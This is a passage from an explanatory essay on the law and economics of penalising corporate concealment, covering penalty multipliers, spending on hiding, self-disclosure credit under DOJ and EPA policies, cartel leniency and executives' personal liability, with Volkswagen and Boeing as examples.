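If the authorities punish one violation in three, the penalty must be more than three times the gain. The factor 1/p, here 3, is the penalty multiplier.

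The same factor applies to harm. American courts can make a company pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily do this only if the company had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a company does $1 billion of harm and has a one-in-three chance of being held liable. If it pays $3 billion when it is held liable ($1 billion in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages), its average payment equals the harm.

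| Detection probability | Multiplier | Penalty that cancels a $100 million gain | Penalty that covers $1 billion of harm | Punitive damages per dollar of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $100 million | $1 billion | $0 |
| 50% | 2 | $200 million | $2 billion | $1 |
| 33% | 3 | $300 million | $3 billion | $2 |
| 20% | 5 | $500 million | $5 billion | $4 |
| 10% | 10 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $9 |
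| 2% | 50 | $5 billion | $50 billion | $49 |

A penalty above G/p, the gain from concealment divided by the probability of detection, makes concealment unprofitable. If the penalty is based on harm instead, a company will still conceal when it gains more than others lose. That makes sense for driving or manufacturing, whose benefits justify some harm, but a legislature that requires disclosure presumably wants companies to disclose every time.

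For that purpose the penalty doesn't have to be exact. In another example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the chance of detection is 25%. Dividing the harm by the probability gives a fine of $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 would lead people to take the precaution. Even a $10,000 fine would do no damage if courts never made mistakes, because anyone could avoid it by complying. A company can also avoid a penalty for concealment by disclosing, so a court can set the penalty well above G/p.

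The court still needs a rough estimate of p, the share of violations that come to light. If it assumes a third when the true share is a tenth, it will set the penalty at three times the gain, and the company's expected penalty will be only 30% of the gain.

American law bases punitive damages more on how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is than on the chance of escaping liability. The Supreme Court also limits them to about ten times compensatory damages, a ceiling that Calandrillo (2010) thinks makes no economic sense. With compensation included, a company at that ceiling pays eleven times the harm, which is enough to deter it only if the chance of having to pay is at least 9%.

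### What the legal formulas allow

Fines have tighter limits than punitive damages. The Alternative Fines Act, which capped Boeing's fine, allows up to twice the gain or twice the loss. The multipliers in the federal sentencing guidelines run from 0.05–0.2 for the least culpable companies to 2–4 for the most culpable. European law often caps fines at a share of worldwide annual revenue instead. The cap is 10% for cartels. For the most serious breaches of data protection law, it is 4%, or €20 million if that is higher.

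The table applies these formulas to a company that gains $100 million by concealing, causes $1 billion of harm and has a turnover of $5 billion. It shows how high p must be for the largest possible fine to make concealment unprofitable.

| Formula | Largest fine | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gain | $200 million | 50% |
| Twice the loss | $2 billion | 5% |
| Guidelines, most culpable (4 × gain) | $400 million | 25% |
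| Guidelines, least culpable (0.2 × gain) | $20 million | Over 100% |
| 10% of turnover | $500 million | 20% |
| 4% of turnover | $200 million | 50% |

The guidelines can't override the statutory maximum, so a multiplier of 4 shrinks to 2 for a single charge if nobody lost more than the company gained. A separate civil order to give up the gain would help by raising the company's total loss to three times the gain, which would lower the break-even probability from 50% to 33%. The best estimate of how often accounting fraud comes to light is also 33%, but technical concealment may well be harder to find.

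Obstruction of justice is the factor in the culpability score that comes closest to measuring how well a company hid its offense. It adds 3 points, which can raise the top multiplier from 2 to 3.2. That increase would make up for a cover-up that cut the detection probability from 50% to 31%, but not for one that cut it to 10%.

A turnover cap depends on the company's size rather than on how much it gains from concealment. With a turnover of $100 billion, the company in the table could face a cartel fine of $10 billion, and the break-even probability would be 1%. With a turnover of $500 million, the largest fine would be $50 million, half the gain. Turnover caps are therefore weakest against young companies with little revenue but a lot to gain.

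Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to fine carmakers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Volkswagen may have saved about €400 per car on equipment, so the break-even probability at the maximum fine would be 1.3%. But the American maximum was similarly high when Volkswagen was cheating, and the company said it had expected to pay far less. Actual penalties can be hard to predict. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of the variation in what companies paid.

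### Companies that cannot pay

A company with few assets can ignore most of a large penalty. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety.

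In Shavell's model, companies that must pay for every accident take more care the more assets they have, and the poorest take none. A negligence rule reduces this lack of care because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. Companies then take proper care even when their assets are somewhat less than the harm they could do.

A duty to disclose resembles a negligence rule, since an honest company pays nothing. If the chance of detection (p) is 20%, a large enough fine can deter a company that gains $100 million by concealing if it has a little over $500 million in assets, even if the harm is $1 billion. If it has only $400 million, no fine will deter it unless p rises above 25%. A larger company can create the same problem by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

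Insurance solves little of this. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else, so people with few assets may reasonably choose not to buy it. Insurers can improve safety if they can observe a customer's precautions and set premiums to match, but Shavell notes that they may be unable to tell how well a utility trains its operators. They would have even more trouble accounting for a test result that the company was hiding from everyone.

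### Who ends up paying

Even when a company can pay, the people who hid the information may lose nothing. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the culpable employees. This doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence, because shareholders who expect to pay have a reason to demand better controls, but very large penalties look unjust when they fall on people who weren't responsible.

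A fine that ruins a company can also hurt its customers by reducing competition. *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement* (Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide, 2021) models a government that buys from the lowest bidder in a market where firms' costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With N bidders, the expected price is 2/(N + 1) of that maximum. Losing one of ten bidders would raise the expected price by 10%, while losing one of two would raise it by 50%.

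A government that cares about prices may therefore be lenient with a company that has few rivals, even if the company has no improper influence over it. Boeing, for example, has only one large rival in airliners. Auriol and colleagues suggest being suspicious when the corporate penalty is negligible and the individuals responsible also go unpunished. But leniency weakens deterrence even when it is innocent, because a company that knows the government is unwilling to ruin it will expect a smaller F than the law allows.

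### Minor offenses and honest companies

If a legislature sets the maximum penalty for every kind of concealment, the penalty won't deter a company that has already hidden something minor from hiding something worse. Suppose a company faces a $500 million fine for hiding one trivial result, and the same fine if it also hides a serious defect. Hiding the defect would earn it another $60 million and, if the chance of detection stays at 20%, add nothing to its expected penalty. If the fine for the serious defect were $400 million higher, hiding it would add $80 million to the expected penalty, more than the company would gain, so it would disclose the defect.

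Economists call this marginal deterrence. To get it, the state has to keep penalties for minor offenses well below the maximum, which may leave some minor offenses undeterred. The state can also put more effort into detecting serious offenses. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of using more police to catch kidnappers who kill their victims. This second approach works less well when one inspection can uncover offenses of every size, because the inspector can't choose a different detection probability, p, for each.

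Large penalties also frighten honest companies, because courts make mistakes. The honest firm in the earlier example has a 5% chance of wrongly receiving a $400 million penalty, an expected loss of $20 million, so it would drop a product that would have earned $15 million. A $1 billion penalty would raise the expected loss to $50 million, and the firm would then drop even a product that would have earned $45 million. Companies that stay in the market may take excessive precautions to avoid a wrongful penalty. If they have a duty to disclose, they might send the regulator thousands of trivial test results, which would make the important ones harder to find.

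### How a larger penalty buys more hiding

The penalties worked out above assume a fixed p, but a company can lower p by spending money on hiding. If it spends an amount e, its total cost of concealing is

p(e) × F + e.

The company chooses e to make this total as small as possible, and conceals if the total is less than G.

Suppose the detection probability is 40% if the company spends nothing on hiding, 20% if it spends $10 million, and 10% if it spends a total of $30 million. These figures follow the formula p(e) = 40%/(1 + e/10), where e is spending on hiding in millions of dollars. The company keeps spending until another dollar spent on hiding would lower the expected penalty by only a dollar.

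| Penalty (F) | Spending on hiding (e) | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Total cost of concealing | Cost if hiding were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | 20% | $20 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| $400 million | $30 million | 10% | $40 million | $70 million | $160 million |
| $900 million | $50 million | 6.7% | $60 million | $110 million | $360 million |
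| $1.6 billion | $70 million | 5% | $80 million | $150 million | $640 million |

A penalty sixteen times larger makes concealment only five times as costly. If the company stood to gain $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $756 million to deter it, compared with $250 million if it couldn't hide.

In this model, a higher penalty still always deters more than a lower one. Sanchirico explains why a small increase deters about as much as it would if hiding stayed the same. The company has already spent up to the point where an extra dollar of hiding saves a dollar of expected penalty, so a little more hiding gains it almost nothing. At a penalty of $400 million and a 10% chance of detection, another $1 million of penalty adds about $100,000 to the cost of concealing. A large increase adds less than it would if hiding stayed the same. Raising the penalty from $400 million to $900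 million would add $50 million to the cost if the chance of detection stayed at 10%, but it adds $40 million because the company hides more.

The failure is more serious when the higher penalty doesn't deter a company. A company with $200 million to gain will conceal at every penalty in the table. Raising the penalty from $400 million to $900 million only makes the company hide better, which cuts its chance of being found out by a third. If it is hiding a dangerous defect, the higher penalty makes the public less safe.

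Other models produce similar paradoxes. In *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais finds that tougher policies can lead to more crimes but fewer arrests. He still concludes that the highest possible fine is best for society if offenders' hiding responds more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find that a higher fine for price-fixing can lead cartels to overcharge customers more, but only if a leniency program is in force.

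A higher penalty won't lead a company to hide more if it has no useful way left to do so, or if nothing it does can affect the inspection. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* reports that the highest fine is best when inspections come as a surprise but may not be when the regulator announces them. The official emissions test that Volkswagen's software recognized was in effect an announced inspection.

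### Punishing the cover-up

Lawmakers often punish cover-ups separately. Sanchirico shows that this can add only limited deterrence against the original offense, because the company can always choose not to cover it up. In the example, with a $400 million penalty, concealment costs the company a total of $70 million if it covers up the offense and $160 million if it doesn't. A separate penalty for the cover-up, however large, could not raise that cost above $160 million.

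To deter a cover-up, the penalty for it has to exceed the penalty the company could avoid by hiding the original offence. European competition law sets the cover-up penalty lower. A cartel member can be fined up to 10% of its turnover for the cartel, but only up to 1% for giving investigators misleading information. A company facing those two fines is in the same position as Volkswagen in the earlier example, where lying carried the lower expected penalty unless the chance of being caught was above 91%.

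Some hiding is also legal or impossible to punish. Sanchirico reports that the railroad Union Pacific, which faced lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". Avoiding written records hurts companies, since people forget things and misunderstand each other, but prosecutors can hardly charge anyone over a memo that was never written. According to *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, deterring the kinds of hiding that the law can punish may therefore fail to reduce hiding overall. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that companies make their operations harder for environmental inspectors to check.

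Making hiding less effective avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose better protection for engineering records meant that the company had to spend $40 million, rather than $10 million, to cut the detection probability from 40% to 20%. At a penalty of $400 million, its best choice would be to spend that $40 million, bringing the total cost of concealing, including the expected penalty, to $120 million. That would deter a company with $100 million to gain, without raising the penalty. A company with $200 million to gain would still conceal, but its chance of being found out would be 20% instead of 10%.

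### Losses the law does not impose

A company's total loss, F, can be much larger than its legal penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out.

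Some of that fall merely corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted this correction and the expected legal penalties, and attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and investors would offer the company worse terms. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost:

- $1.00 when the price corrected
- $0.36 from legal penalties
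- $2.71 from lost reputation

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. If the inflated dollar counts as the gain, misreporting becomes unprofitable when the chance of detection reaches about 25%. Without the reputational loss, that threshold would be 74%. The estimated detection rate for accounting fraud, one in three, lies between the two, so reputational losses may make such fraud unprofitable on average. The calculation is rough, because a company doesn't receive the inflation in its share price, and the effect of anything else that investors learned from the news would count as lost reputation. The companies that escaped detection might also have lost less if caught.

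*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found, by contrast, that a polluter's market value fell by about as much as its legal penalties, so little of the fall could be due to lost reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this with the original data and found the same in more recent cases.

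The difference probably depends on who the victims are. Investors who have read false accounts can demand a higher return, and customers who feel cheated can go elsewhere. People who live downwind of a factory usually buy nothing from it, so they cannot take their business away, and the factory's customers have received what they paid for.

British evidence supports this explanation. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied financial firms whose punishment became public in a single announcement, which makes the market's reaction easier to interpret. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but occurred only when the misconduct harmed customers or investors. The same researchers concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

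Foreign bribery can be profitable even for companies that are caught, when neither the law nor the market imposes a large loss. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) found in *Foreign Bribery* that the reputational loss was negligible and that, on average, companies that were caught still didn't lose money on the projects they had paid bribes for. Even if every bribe in their sample had been certain to be detected, the average one would not have been unprofitable.

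Concealing a technical fact can harm both a company's customers and other people. Volkswagen deceived its customers, who thought they were buying clean cars, and polluted the air of people who had never bought a Volkswagen. Buyers might have cared much less if the company had hidden the pollution but advertised nothing about it.

Suppose a company gains $100 million by keeping a secret and has a one-in-three chance of being caught. Deterring it requires a total loss of more than $300 million. If damage to its reputation reliably cost it 7.5 times the legal penalty, a legal penalty of about $35 million would be enough. If the secret endangered only people who don't do business with the company, the legal penalty would have to make up the whole $300 million.

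## Credit for companies that report themselves

Self-disclosure credit reduces the penalty for a company that reports its own violation before the authorities find it. In the earlier example, Volkswagen was better off lying in 2014 than confessing unless its chance of being caught was above 91%, because lying made the penalty only 10% larger. If credit for confessing had halved the penalty, that threshold would have fallen to 0.5/1.1, or 45%.

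### When a company will report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's model. If R is the reduced penalty, a company that has already offended does better by reporting when

R < p × F.

If a company faces a $600 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, staying silent costs it $120 million on average, so it would report if reporting cost $115 million.

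Before it offends, a company compares its gain with the smaller of R and p × F. The table shows how R affects both decisions.

| Penalty for reporting (R) | Does an offender report? | Offending pays if the gain is above |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | No | $120 million |
| $115 million | Yes | $115 million |
| $30 million | Yes | $30 million |

A reduced penalty of $115 million hardly weakens deterrence, because it changes the decision only for companies that would gain between $115 million and $120 million. But if the reduced penalty is $30 million, a company can gain $100 million by hiding a test result, confess, and keep $70 million. Without the credit, the expected penalty of $120 million would have deterred it.

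This danger is greatest when the company gains quickly and can keep what it gains, for example by launching a product six months early and then confessing. Ordering the company to give up the profits removes most of the incentive to do this.

Self-reporting saves the authorities the cost of finding and proving the violation, and it spares the offender the risk of a much larger penalty. Kaplow and Shavell also mention that early warning of a toxic spill can limit the damage. Early warning is probably the most important benefit when a company has hidden safety information. If Boeing had told the FAA in 2017 what its pilots had left out, the FAA could have reconsidered pilot training before either crash.

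The penalty discount needed to make a company report itself is 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection. The discount is 80% when that chance is 20%, and 40% when it is 60%. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one when the police have a lot.

If every company gets the same penalty discount for reporting itself, the companies that come forward will be those most likely to be caught anyway. Suppose two companies each face a $600 million penalty if caught. One has a 40% chance of being caught, and the other, which has hidden its secret better, has a 10% chance. If reporting costs $115 million, the first will report because its expected penalty is $240 million, while the second will stay silent because its expected penalty is only $60 million.

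A company may also confess to a minor offense to hide a worse one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several offenses, the authorities keep examining people who admit to lesser ones and punish false reports as heavily as they can. Volkswagen made this kind of partial admission in September 2015 and continued to deny that its larger engines contained forbidden software.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

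Kaplow and Shavell consider an offender that knows what it has done, but a company's board often doesn't know and has to decide whether to find out. Employees who expect an internal investigation may offend less, but investigations also create records and witnesses that help the authorities discover any remaining wrongdoing. Strict liability makes a company pay for its employees' offenses however hard it tried to prevent them. The law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that it can therefore discourage companies from investigating. According to Auriol and colleagues, governments came to recognize that overly strict liability encourages hiding, and most now consider whether the company was negligent.

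Suppose there is a 10% chance that employees are concealing something for which the company could lose $400 million. Regular investigations would reduce that chance to 6%, but would raise the authorities' chance of discovering any concealment from 20% to 50%. For simplicity, assume the investigations cost nothing and find everything.

| Company's policy | Chance of concealment | Chance of a penalty if there is concealment | Penalty | Expected cost |
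|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 10% | 20% | $400 million | $8 million |
| Look, but stay silent | 6% | 50% | $400 million | $12 million |
| Look and report, no credit | 6% | 100% | $400 million | $24 million |
| Look and report, with credit | 6% | 100% | $130 million | $7.8 million |

Without credit, the cheapest policy is not to look, although it leads to the most concealment.

In *Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal*, a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, Oxford law professor John Armour applied this reasoning to Volkswagen. Using a gain of $5 billion and a cost of $18 billion, he calculated that cheating would have been profitable on average if the chance of being caught was below about 25%. But he thought it highly implausible that management had deliberately made that choice, and more plausible that a chief executive might have had a vague suspicion about junior engineers. Investigating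 would have alienated the engineers and made the authorities more likely to learn of any past cheating. If the chance of discovery seemed low, ignoring the suspicion could have maximized expected profit.

In 1997, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed keeping companies strictly liable but predictably reducing penalties for those that police themselves, report what they find and cooperate. Getting a company to look for concealment takes a larger reduction than getting it to report what it already knows. In the example, a company that has found concealment will report it if the reduced penalty is below $200 million, since staying silent would mean a 50% chance of losing $400 million. But it will look only if the reduced penalty is below about $133 million. A reduced penalty of $150 million would therefore lead companies that had already found concealment to report it, but give the others no reason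 to look.

Predictable credit matters because a company decides whether to investigate itself before it knows what it will find. Auriol and colleagues reviewed 50 cases from five European countries and concluded that leniency for companies that reported themselves was neither predictable nor large enough.

### What American prosecutors offer

Over the past decade, the Justice Department has become more predictable in how it treats companies that report themselves. In 2016 it began offering companies that reported foreign bribery a chance of a declination, a formal decision not to prosecute. In May 2025 its Criminal Division promised a declination to any company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully, fixes the problem promptly and has no aggravating circumstances (*Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*). The company still has to give up its profits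 from the misconduct and compensate victims, and the department publishes the decision.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice extended this approach to all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The table summarizes the current terms, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* describes them in more detail.

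| Company's conduct | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Meets all four conditions | No prosecution and no criminal fine |
| Cooperates and fixes the problem, but its good-faith report doesn't qualify or there are aggravating circumstances (a "near miss") | Non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no independent monitor, and 50–75% off the lowest fine in the guidelines |
| Stays silent, or falls short on cooperation or repairs | Prosecutors decide, with at most 50% off the fine |

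The 2025 version gave every near miss a 75% reduction.

A report doesn't count as voluntary if the department already knew of the misconduct, if discovery was imminent, or if the company already had a duty to tell the department. It must also be reasonably prompt. An official said in 2023 that disclosures within about six months had generally been timely (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026, *The Disclosure Calculus*), but prosecutors rejected one made after about nine months. If an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting it within 120 days of the internal report.

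Aggravating circumstances include how serious and widespread the misconduct was, how much harm it did, and the company's record. Since March 2026, any criminal resolution in the past five years counts against a company, and so does an older one for similar misconduct. Prosecutors may decline to prosecute despite these circumstances.

The terms are less generous than they look, because a company that receives a declination must give up its gain. Take the earlier firm that conceals to gain $100 million because it sees only a 20% chance of losing $400 million. Reporting later would mean handing over the $100 million, which is more than the $80 million it expects to lose by staying silent. Reporting is therefore unattractive unless something has changed. Detection may have become more likely, for example because an employee is threatening to talk, or the board may have discovered something that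 employees did without its knowledge. If the investigation and related lawsuits would cost another $30 million, the company would expect to save money by reporting only if it put the chance of detection above 32.5%.

Credit for companies that cooperate after being caught also weakens the incentive to report. If only the fine mattered, a 75% reduction would persuade a company to report when it saw more than a 25% chance of being caught and paying in full. If it could get 50% off by cooperating after being caught, it would report only when it saw more than a 50% chance of being caught. A near-miss report that earned only a 50% reduction would then save nothing compared with staying silent and cooperating if caught, even if detection was certain. Andrews and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, write that some clients stay silent because the department may never find the misconduct and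 they can still earn meaningful credit if it does.

The first cases under the new policy show that timing matters. Bosch received the first declination in June 2026 and agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Bosch had reported itself before finishing its internal investigation.

Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes the first near-miss agreement, which went to Extreme Networks, a networking equipment maker, that October. Employees in Russia had allegedly hidden from the company's compliance staff that the real customer was a weapons manufacturer. A whistleblower raised part of the problem in April 2022 and the company investigated, but it did not tell prosecutors until October, days before a journalist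 published the story. It paid about $976,000 to settle the criminal case and another $1.5 million to the Treasury. Together, the payments were about five times its revenue from the sales.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a confession made just before publication deserves little credit, because discovery is almost certain by then. But prosecutors gave weight to the company's earlier efforts to investigate, which Arlen and Kraakman would reward.

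The policy may be weakest after a disaster, because treating severe harm as an aggravating circumstance leaves companies less to gain by telling the truth. Under today's terms, the deaths in the first 737 MAX crash could have disqualified Boeing from a guaranteed declination, even though the months after that crash were when the FAA most urgently needed to know everything Boeing knew. The same rule does give companies a reason to report before an accident happens.

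### How the EPA's policy differs

The EPA has had a separate policy on self-reporting since 1995, last revised in 2000. It deals mainly with civil penalties, which the agency divides into the money a company saved by breaking the rules and an additional amount for the seriousness of the violation. A company that meets nine conditions doesn't pay the additional amount. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, that amount is reduced by 75%. The agency can still recover the savings, much as the Justice Department requires a company to give up its profits.

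The extra 25% for systematic discovery directly addresses Arlen's problem, because it rewards companies for looking for violations. The EPA also sets clearer deadlines than prosecutors, who ask only for reasonable promptness. A company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60.

The EPA's policy excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring and violations that cause serious actual harm. The EPA can still recommend prosecution if managers concealed or condoned violations, or if senior officials were knowingly involved. The policy is therefore more useful to a factory that finds a faulty filter than to a carmaker whose supervisors approved a defeat device.

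A company that reports a violation only to the EPA can't assume that prosecutors will give it credit. Under the Justice Department's 2024 policy on environmental crime, a report made only to a regulator didn't qualify. Beveridge & Diamond note that the 2026 policy allows but doesn't require prosecutors to accept one in appropriate cases. A company that has hidden a technical fact would naturally correct the record with its regulator first, so this uncertainty could discourage the disclosure that matters most for safety.

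### Why cartel members confess

In a cartel, the first company to confess can escape its fine entirely while the others pay. The Justice Department introduced a leniency program for cartels in 1978. A 1993 revision made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who confessed along with the company.

Nathan Miller tested the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using cartels that the department uncovered between 1985 and 2005. In his model, after a successful reform, discoveries first jump as existing cartels come to light, then fall below the old level because fewer new ones form. The American data followed this pattern. Miller estimated that the reform raised the rate of cartel detection by 62% and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59%. Another enforcement change around the same time could have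 produced a similar pattern, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

Leniency programs have also exposed collusion over technology. Daimler revealed a cartel with Volkswagen and BMW over diesel emissions technology and received immunity from a fine of about €727 million. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million, after a 45% leniency reduction for cooperating, and BMW about €373 million, with no leniency reduction. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but for more than five years they avoided competing to do so, partly by coordinating the sizes of their urea solution tanks.

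When the Commission opened the case in 2018, it said it had no indication that the companies had coordinated over illegal defeat devices. Daimler could get immunity by revealing an agreement it had been part of, but it had no comparable way to get immunity by revealing Volkswagen's own use of the devices.

### Whether employees can take the place of accomplices

Suppose a cartel member expects to earn another $100 million if the cartel continues, and has a 15% chance of a $400 million fine. If its partners stay silent, continuing is worth $40 million on average. If a partner confesses first, the member loses $400 million. Confessing first would earn it nothing and cost it nothing. If x is the chance that a partner will confess, staying silent is better only when

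(1 − x) × $40 million > x × $400 million,

which means that x must be below about 9%. Even a little distrust is enough to make the company confess. It may also keep companies from forming a cartel in the first place.

A company that conceals something alone has no partner that might report it, so x is zero. It stays silent and expects to gain $40 million, even though it could get full immunity by reporting itself.

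Its employees can partly fill this role, especially where they can claim a reward for reporting. The 120-day rule adds pressure, because the period starts when an employee reports internally. But if the company has to give up its past gains, reporting is less attractive for it than for a cartel member. If it has earned $50 million from the concealment, reporting costs it that much, and silence is the better choice unless the chance of an employee going to the authorities is at least about 20%.

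Employees also have less to gain by talking than a cartel member does. To earn full credit, a company must tell prosecutors about everyone involved, and neither Bosch's declination nor Extreme Networks' agreement protects individuals from prosecution. An engineer who helped hide a test result therefore has reason to oppose an internal investigation, or to delete the evidence before it begins. A colleague who took no part doesn't risk prosecution, but may know less and could still lose their career by speaking up.

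Antitrust law offers leniency to individuals as well as companies. Under a policy the Justice Department introduced in 1994, an employee who confesses independently of the company to taking part in a cartel can escape prosecution. A similar offer to engineers who help hide what a technology does would raise the company's risk of being reported by its own staff, but some of the people responsible would go unpunished.

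## Personal liability of executives

A fine on a company may do little to deter the manager who decides to hide something. Shareholders pay the fine, while the manager usually keeps the bonus and may have changed jobs before anyone finds out. A manager who owned 0.01% of the stock would bear only $60,000 of a $600 million penalty. Economists call this an agency problem, because the manager acts on behalf of the shareholders but has different interests.

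### When concealment pays for the manager but not the company

Suppose a company saves $100 million by hiding a defect but has a 30% chance of being caught and losing $600 million. The expected penalty is $180 million, so the company loses $80 million on average by hiding the defect.

The manager responsible for the product would earn a $1 million bonus for launching it on time but could lose a job worth $3 million. The manager loses the job only if the company is caught, they still have the job at that point, and they get the blame. If the chances of these are 30%, 50% and 60%, the chance of losing the job is 30% × 50% × 60%, or 9%. The expected loss is $270,000, so hiding the defect earns the manager $730,000 on average.

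Misreporting a company's accounts can pay off financially for its managers, even with the risk of being caught. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, estimated what top managers gained and lost in serious cases from 2003 to 2015. On average, they gained $10 million from pay and stock and lost $26.7 million once the misconduct came out. For a manager with those average figures, misreporting pays if the chance of being caught is below about 37%. The estimated chance of being caught for accounting fraud is slightly lower, at one in three.

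About 26% of the managers in Amiram and colleagues' sample of SEC cases made a net gain even though they were caught. These managers tended to own less stock in their companies, and only 7% lost their jobs around the time of discovery, compared with 39% of the whole sample. If the chance of being caught had been 25%, just over half of all the managers could have expected to profit. The researchers excluded people under criminal investigation because they couldn't put a dollar value on prison, so the results may understate what the worst offenders risk.

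In *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had identified as responsible for misreporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of these had been explicitly fired. Of the 2,206, 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, and the jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

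The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Karpoff and colleagues counted job losses over the whole enforcement period, which can last years, and only among people the authorities had named. Amiram and colleagues also included managers whose companies had faced only a private lawsuit or had corrected their accounts. Managers named by the authorities seem very likely to lose their jobs, but many managers involved in misconduct are never named.

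### The case for punishing employees directly

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state should punish employees when their employer cannot punish them enough. In their example, an employee can take a precaution that costs them $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000.

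After an accident, the firm can at most withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. A precaution that cuts the risk of losing that pay by three percentage points is worth only $970 to the employee, who therefore doesn't take it. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, the same precaution is worth about $4,000, and the employee takes it.

The firm benefits too. It has to pay higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine, but its expected cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because accidents become rarer. Polinsky and Shavell would then subtract the employee's fine from what the firm owes. They argue that a firm that pays for the full harm it causes already has enough incentive to control its staff, so it should pay more only to make up for the cases in which it escapes liability.

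The state can often collect more from an employee than the employer can, because it can threaten to jail someone who doesn't pay. Prison can also deter people whose assets are too small for a fine to matter. Because prison is expensive for society, Polinsky and Shavell would use it only against employees who failed to take the required care. If the threat works, the state rarely has to imprison anyone.

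A company has some advantages over a prosecutor. It can read its own records, delay bonuses until a product has proved safe, and dismiss someone without proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) pointed out that scholars had mostly studied how to divide liability between a firm and its employees, and paid less attention to how the firm's own liability should work. It proposed reducing penalties for companies that police themselves, which would give a company reason to find the people responsible.

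Raising the company's penalty may not lead it to monitor its people more closely. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, might discourage it from monitoring its members.

A company also has little reason to discipline a manager whose concealment is profitable, so personal penalties are most needed in those cases. In the example, the company loses $80 million on average, so it would want to stop the manager. But if the chance of being caught were 10%, the expected penalty would be only $60 million, and the company would gain $40 million on average from the manager's silence. Volkswagen may have been in this position in 2006, when earlier fines had been small.

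### Prosecutions at Volkswagen

American courts imposed the first prison sentences. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's emissions office in Michigan, also pleaded guilty after FBI agents arrested him in Miami at the end of a vacation. American prosecutors charged Winterkorn as well, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

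German courts have convicted more senior people but have mostly given them lighter sentences. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was the highest-ranking executive convicted as of May 2025, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). That month a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud.

| Defendant | Position | Year and country | Sentence |
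|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 2017, United States | 3 years 4 months and a $200,000 fine |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the Michigan emissions office | 2017, United States | 7 years and a $400,000 fine |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | 2023, Germany | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million payment |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | 2025, Germany | 4 years 6 months |
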